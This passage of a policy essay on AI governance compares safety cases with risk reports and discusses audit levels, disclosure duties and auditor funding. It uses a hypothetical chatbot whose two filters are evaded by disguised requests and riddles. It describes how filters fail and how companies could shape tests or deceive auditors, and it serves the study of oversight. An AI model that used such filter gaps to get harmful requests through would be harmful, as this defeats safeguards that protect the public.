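The breaking point listed in the register is useful even before anyone has measured the overlap between the filters. The argument assumes that the second filter misses 1% of what the first missed, and it fails if that share is above 5%. If the same team built both filters from the same examples, a reviewer would have good reason to doubt that the share is below 5%.

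An assessor who uses the company's test requests will probably repeat its mistakes, though. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, measures and failure criteria instead of confirming the company's. If an assessor wrote 1,000 disguised requests, about 90 would get past both filters. Only about 333 of the company's own 10,000 requests were disguised, so it could have run the combined test, found that 0.3% of all requests got past both filters, and still not realised that a determined attacker would succeed far more often.

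Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to keep such tests honest:

- The company can't watch the tests, and can't keep the requests or train its filters on them without the auditor's consent.
- Auditors can record in advance what they will measure and what counts as failure, so they can't adjust the criteria to fit the results.
- If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion. Financial auditors do the same.

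Assessors who start from their own premises may also find a premise missing from the register. For example, the company might have tested the public chatbot thoroughly but supplied a large customer with a version that has different filters. Or somebody might steal the model and run it without filters, in which case the overlap between the filters is irrelevant.

### Who gets to see the register

The regulator needs the whole register, including examples of requests that got through. Businesses that build products on the chatbot need only the conditions they have to meet. Suppose one business makes a chemistry tutor and turns off the first filter because it blocks homework questions. The business might still rely on the figure of 0.01%, although 1% of harmful requests now get through. A short condition, "keep both filters on", would prevent this.

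These businesses also need to know when a condition changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI products depend on another company's model, which may change in ways the product's owner can't control. The owner can't keep its own safety argument up to date unless the model's developer reports changes.

A public summary could say that the company's estimate assumes the two filters' errors are independent, and that the company hasn't tested this. Someone who knew that both filters were trained on the same examples could then object. The summary wouldn't have to describe any harmful requests.

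The last part of disclosure is a duty to report when a premise fails, even if nobody has been harmed. Under its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reports important departures from its described safeguards, generally in its next risk report. These reports appear every three to six months. If the invented chatbot received 1,000 harmful requests a day, about 270 would get past both filters in three months and about 550 in six. A regulator could ask for notice within days when a premise passes its breaking point.

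Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, because competitors could copy their methods and attackers could learn how to get past their filters. The second concern is more serious here, since a report revealing that riddles work would show attackers what to try. But the overlap rate is much less useful to an attacker than the examples behind it, and the company could delay publishing even the rate until it had fixed the filters.

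Someone independent still has to check that the company isn't hiding embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones. Anthropic discloses where it has removed material from a public risk report and aims to give a brief reason. When it commissions a full external review, the reviewers see almost everything and comment publicly on whether the removals were reasonable. But Anthropic has to commission one only if its own Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and also omits information that readers would need to assess the risk. A regulator could require a review in other cases too.

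Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect a company's secrets during an audit. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on devices it monitors, and the company could divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. Secure computing environments can also let auditors test a model while each side keeps its information private. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

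### Safety cases or risk reports

Supporters of more disclosure by companies disagree about what kind of document the companies should write. A risk report collects the evidence for and against danger but, unlike a safety case, doesn't have to conclude that the system is safe enough.

Ryan Greenblatt argued for risk reports in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that asking researchers to argue for safety will make them worse at noticing danger, much as Leveson feared for other industries. He also expects companies to release their models even if they can't make a good safety case, so there would be pressure for the document to make the company look good. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* says a high-assurance case might have to show that the company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe is below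 0.25%, and no company has evidence of that quality.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest redesign of Anthropic's policy, reports feeling some of this pressure. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down if its models crossed certain thresholds before strong enough safeguards were ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, lists this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the change. Karnofsky thinks it is easier to be honest in a report that describes the risk, whatever it is, than in one meant to show that the company has met a standard.

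Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases but criticise the versions AI researchers have proposed. Those versions mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it survived the final tests. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's objection is to badly made safety cases, since a proper one gathers evidence about risk from the start. In the case of the two filters, developers following this approach would have asked whether the designs shared a weakness before building the second one.

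According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the "risk cases" that Haddon-Cave had recommended. A reader of Greenblatt's article also doubted that a different name would make companies more willing to write about extreme dangers.

The disagreement is partly about whether a company should be allowed to proceed when the evidence is unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that one of its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule requiring a convincing safety case would make a company in that position add safeguards or wait, while a rule requiring only a risk report would let it publish the uncertainty and go ahead.

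Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would persuade anybody to stop them. Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases to AI, also has practical reservations about them. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a collection of experts' opinions, he says he prefers risk reports for now because safety cases take more work and would restrict development more. But he also says that thinking about safety cases improved his understanding of AI risks, including the danger that many copies of a model might fail in the same way. An anonymous expert in the same collection thinks companies that want to release potentially unsafe AI should have to argue that it is safe enough.

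Which document a regulator demands should depend on whether it can stop a release. If it can, the company should have to make a safety case, because the regulator needs a claim it can reject. If the law only requires disclosure, a risk report is probably more informative and gives the company less reason to disguise its doubts. Either document could include the premise register, and both would show the missing test of the two filters equally well.

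### Who assesses, and who pays

This question became urgent in the United States in December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The underlying accord is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

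"External auditor" can mean very different things. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance, and the auditor relies on different premises at each level. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | Estimated cost | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months on one system | $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says |
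| 2 | Several months, with interviews and internal documents | $1 million or more | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3 | Several years, with full access | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4 | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |

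Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Level 1 would be enough to find the problem with the two filters, because it lets auditors switch safety filters on and off. They could send the same requests through each filter alone and compare which ones each filter missed.

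Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of this work, because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all of it. A separate body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues think government involvement is probably necessary at level 4. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say safety cases could be used in both self-regulation and government regulation, but that government regulation would need a public body that can receive them securely and review them competently. Lee and colleagues would let either a government body or an accredited third party check a safety case. The approved version would then be stored in a registry that oversight organisations can search.

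Experts are scarce both inside and outside government. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety testing of frontier AI. Of two leading non-profit testers, METR had roughly 21–50 staff and Apollo Research had 15–20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so a well-funded public body can evidently recruit people who understand these systems.

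Payment is a bigger problem than who employs the assessors. When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the company could respond to a harsh report by hiring someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a rubber stamp, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis.

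Other professions limit the share of income an auditor may get from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to apply to AI auditors. An auditor paid equally by the six companies in the White House accord, and by no one else, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher.

They list other possible payers, including insurers, customers in high-risk industries, a fund run by the regulator and a levy on the whole industry. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about how well these work, but at level 3 they would no longer let the audited company pay directly. Insurers have good reason to want accurate estimates of ordinary losses, but less reason to care about a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt them anyway.

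The most promising arrangement is for the regulator to assign private auditors and pay them from a levy, while keeping enough experts of its own to repeat some of their tests. The auditors would then have no reason to compete for the company's approval. The regulator's staff also wouldn't have to examine every premise themselves, which was more than the FAA office that supervised Boeing could do. Auditors might still feel pressure to please a company they hope to work for later, so Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

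A small developer could struggle to afford an audit. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold for audits. For a start-up with revenue of $5 million, even the cheapest level-1 audit would take 6%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such costs might lead some start-ups to abandon products, and mention that knowledgeable regulators could grant quick exemptions. Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

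Exempting companies based only on size would be risky, because a small company can build a model that is dangerous in one field, such as biology. The register is much cheaper than an audit, so a regulator could ask every developer of a potentially dangerous model for a short one, then use the levy to pay for audits of small companies whose entries look worrying.

### Fixed values in a young science

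Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore prefers to ask for a strong argument, judged by a third party. Karnofsky adds that a commitment fixed too early can lead a company to work on the wrong thing. Buhl and colleagues, as quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, argue that safety cases adapt better to new technology than government rules do, and that they encourage companies to invent better safeguards. They concede that rules are easier to enforce, more transparent and cheaper to follow.

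Brundage and colleagues give an example of a fixed number going out of date. Early rules identified the most advanced models by the computing power used in their initial training. Developers now rely more on later training and on extra computing while the model answers, so the old measure leaves out part of what makes a model capable.

But discretion also lets the company pick a favourable value. An AI regulator could compromise by setting cautious default values that a company can replace once it has evidence, as the EU does in its rules for driverless vehicles.

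For the two filters, the default assumption could be that the second catches nothing the first has missed. The company would then have to report a combined miss rate of 1%, twenty times its own limit of 0.05%, which would give it a strong reason to test the filters together. The test would lower the reported rate to 0.3%. Since that is still too high, the company might replace the second filter with one built by a different team from different examples. If the new filter missed only 4% of what the first missed, the combined rate would be 0.04%. That would meet the limit for the mix of requests in the test, but the assessor would still have to try the riddles.
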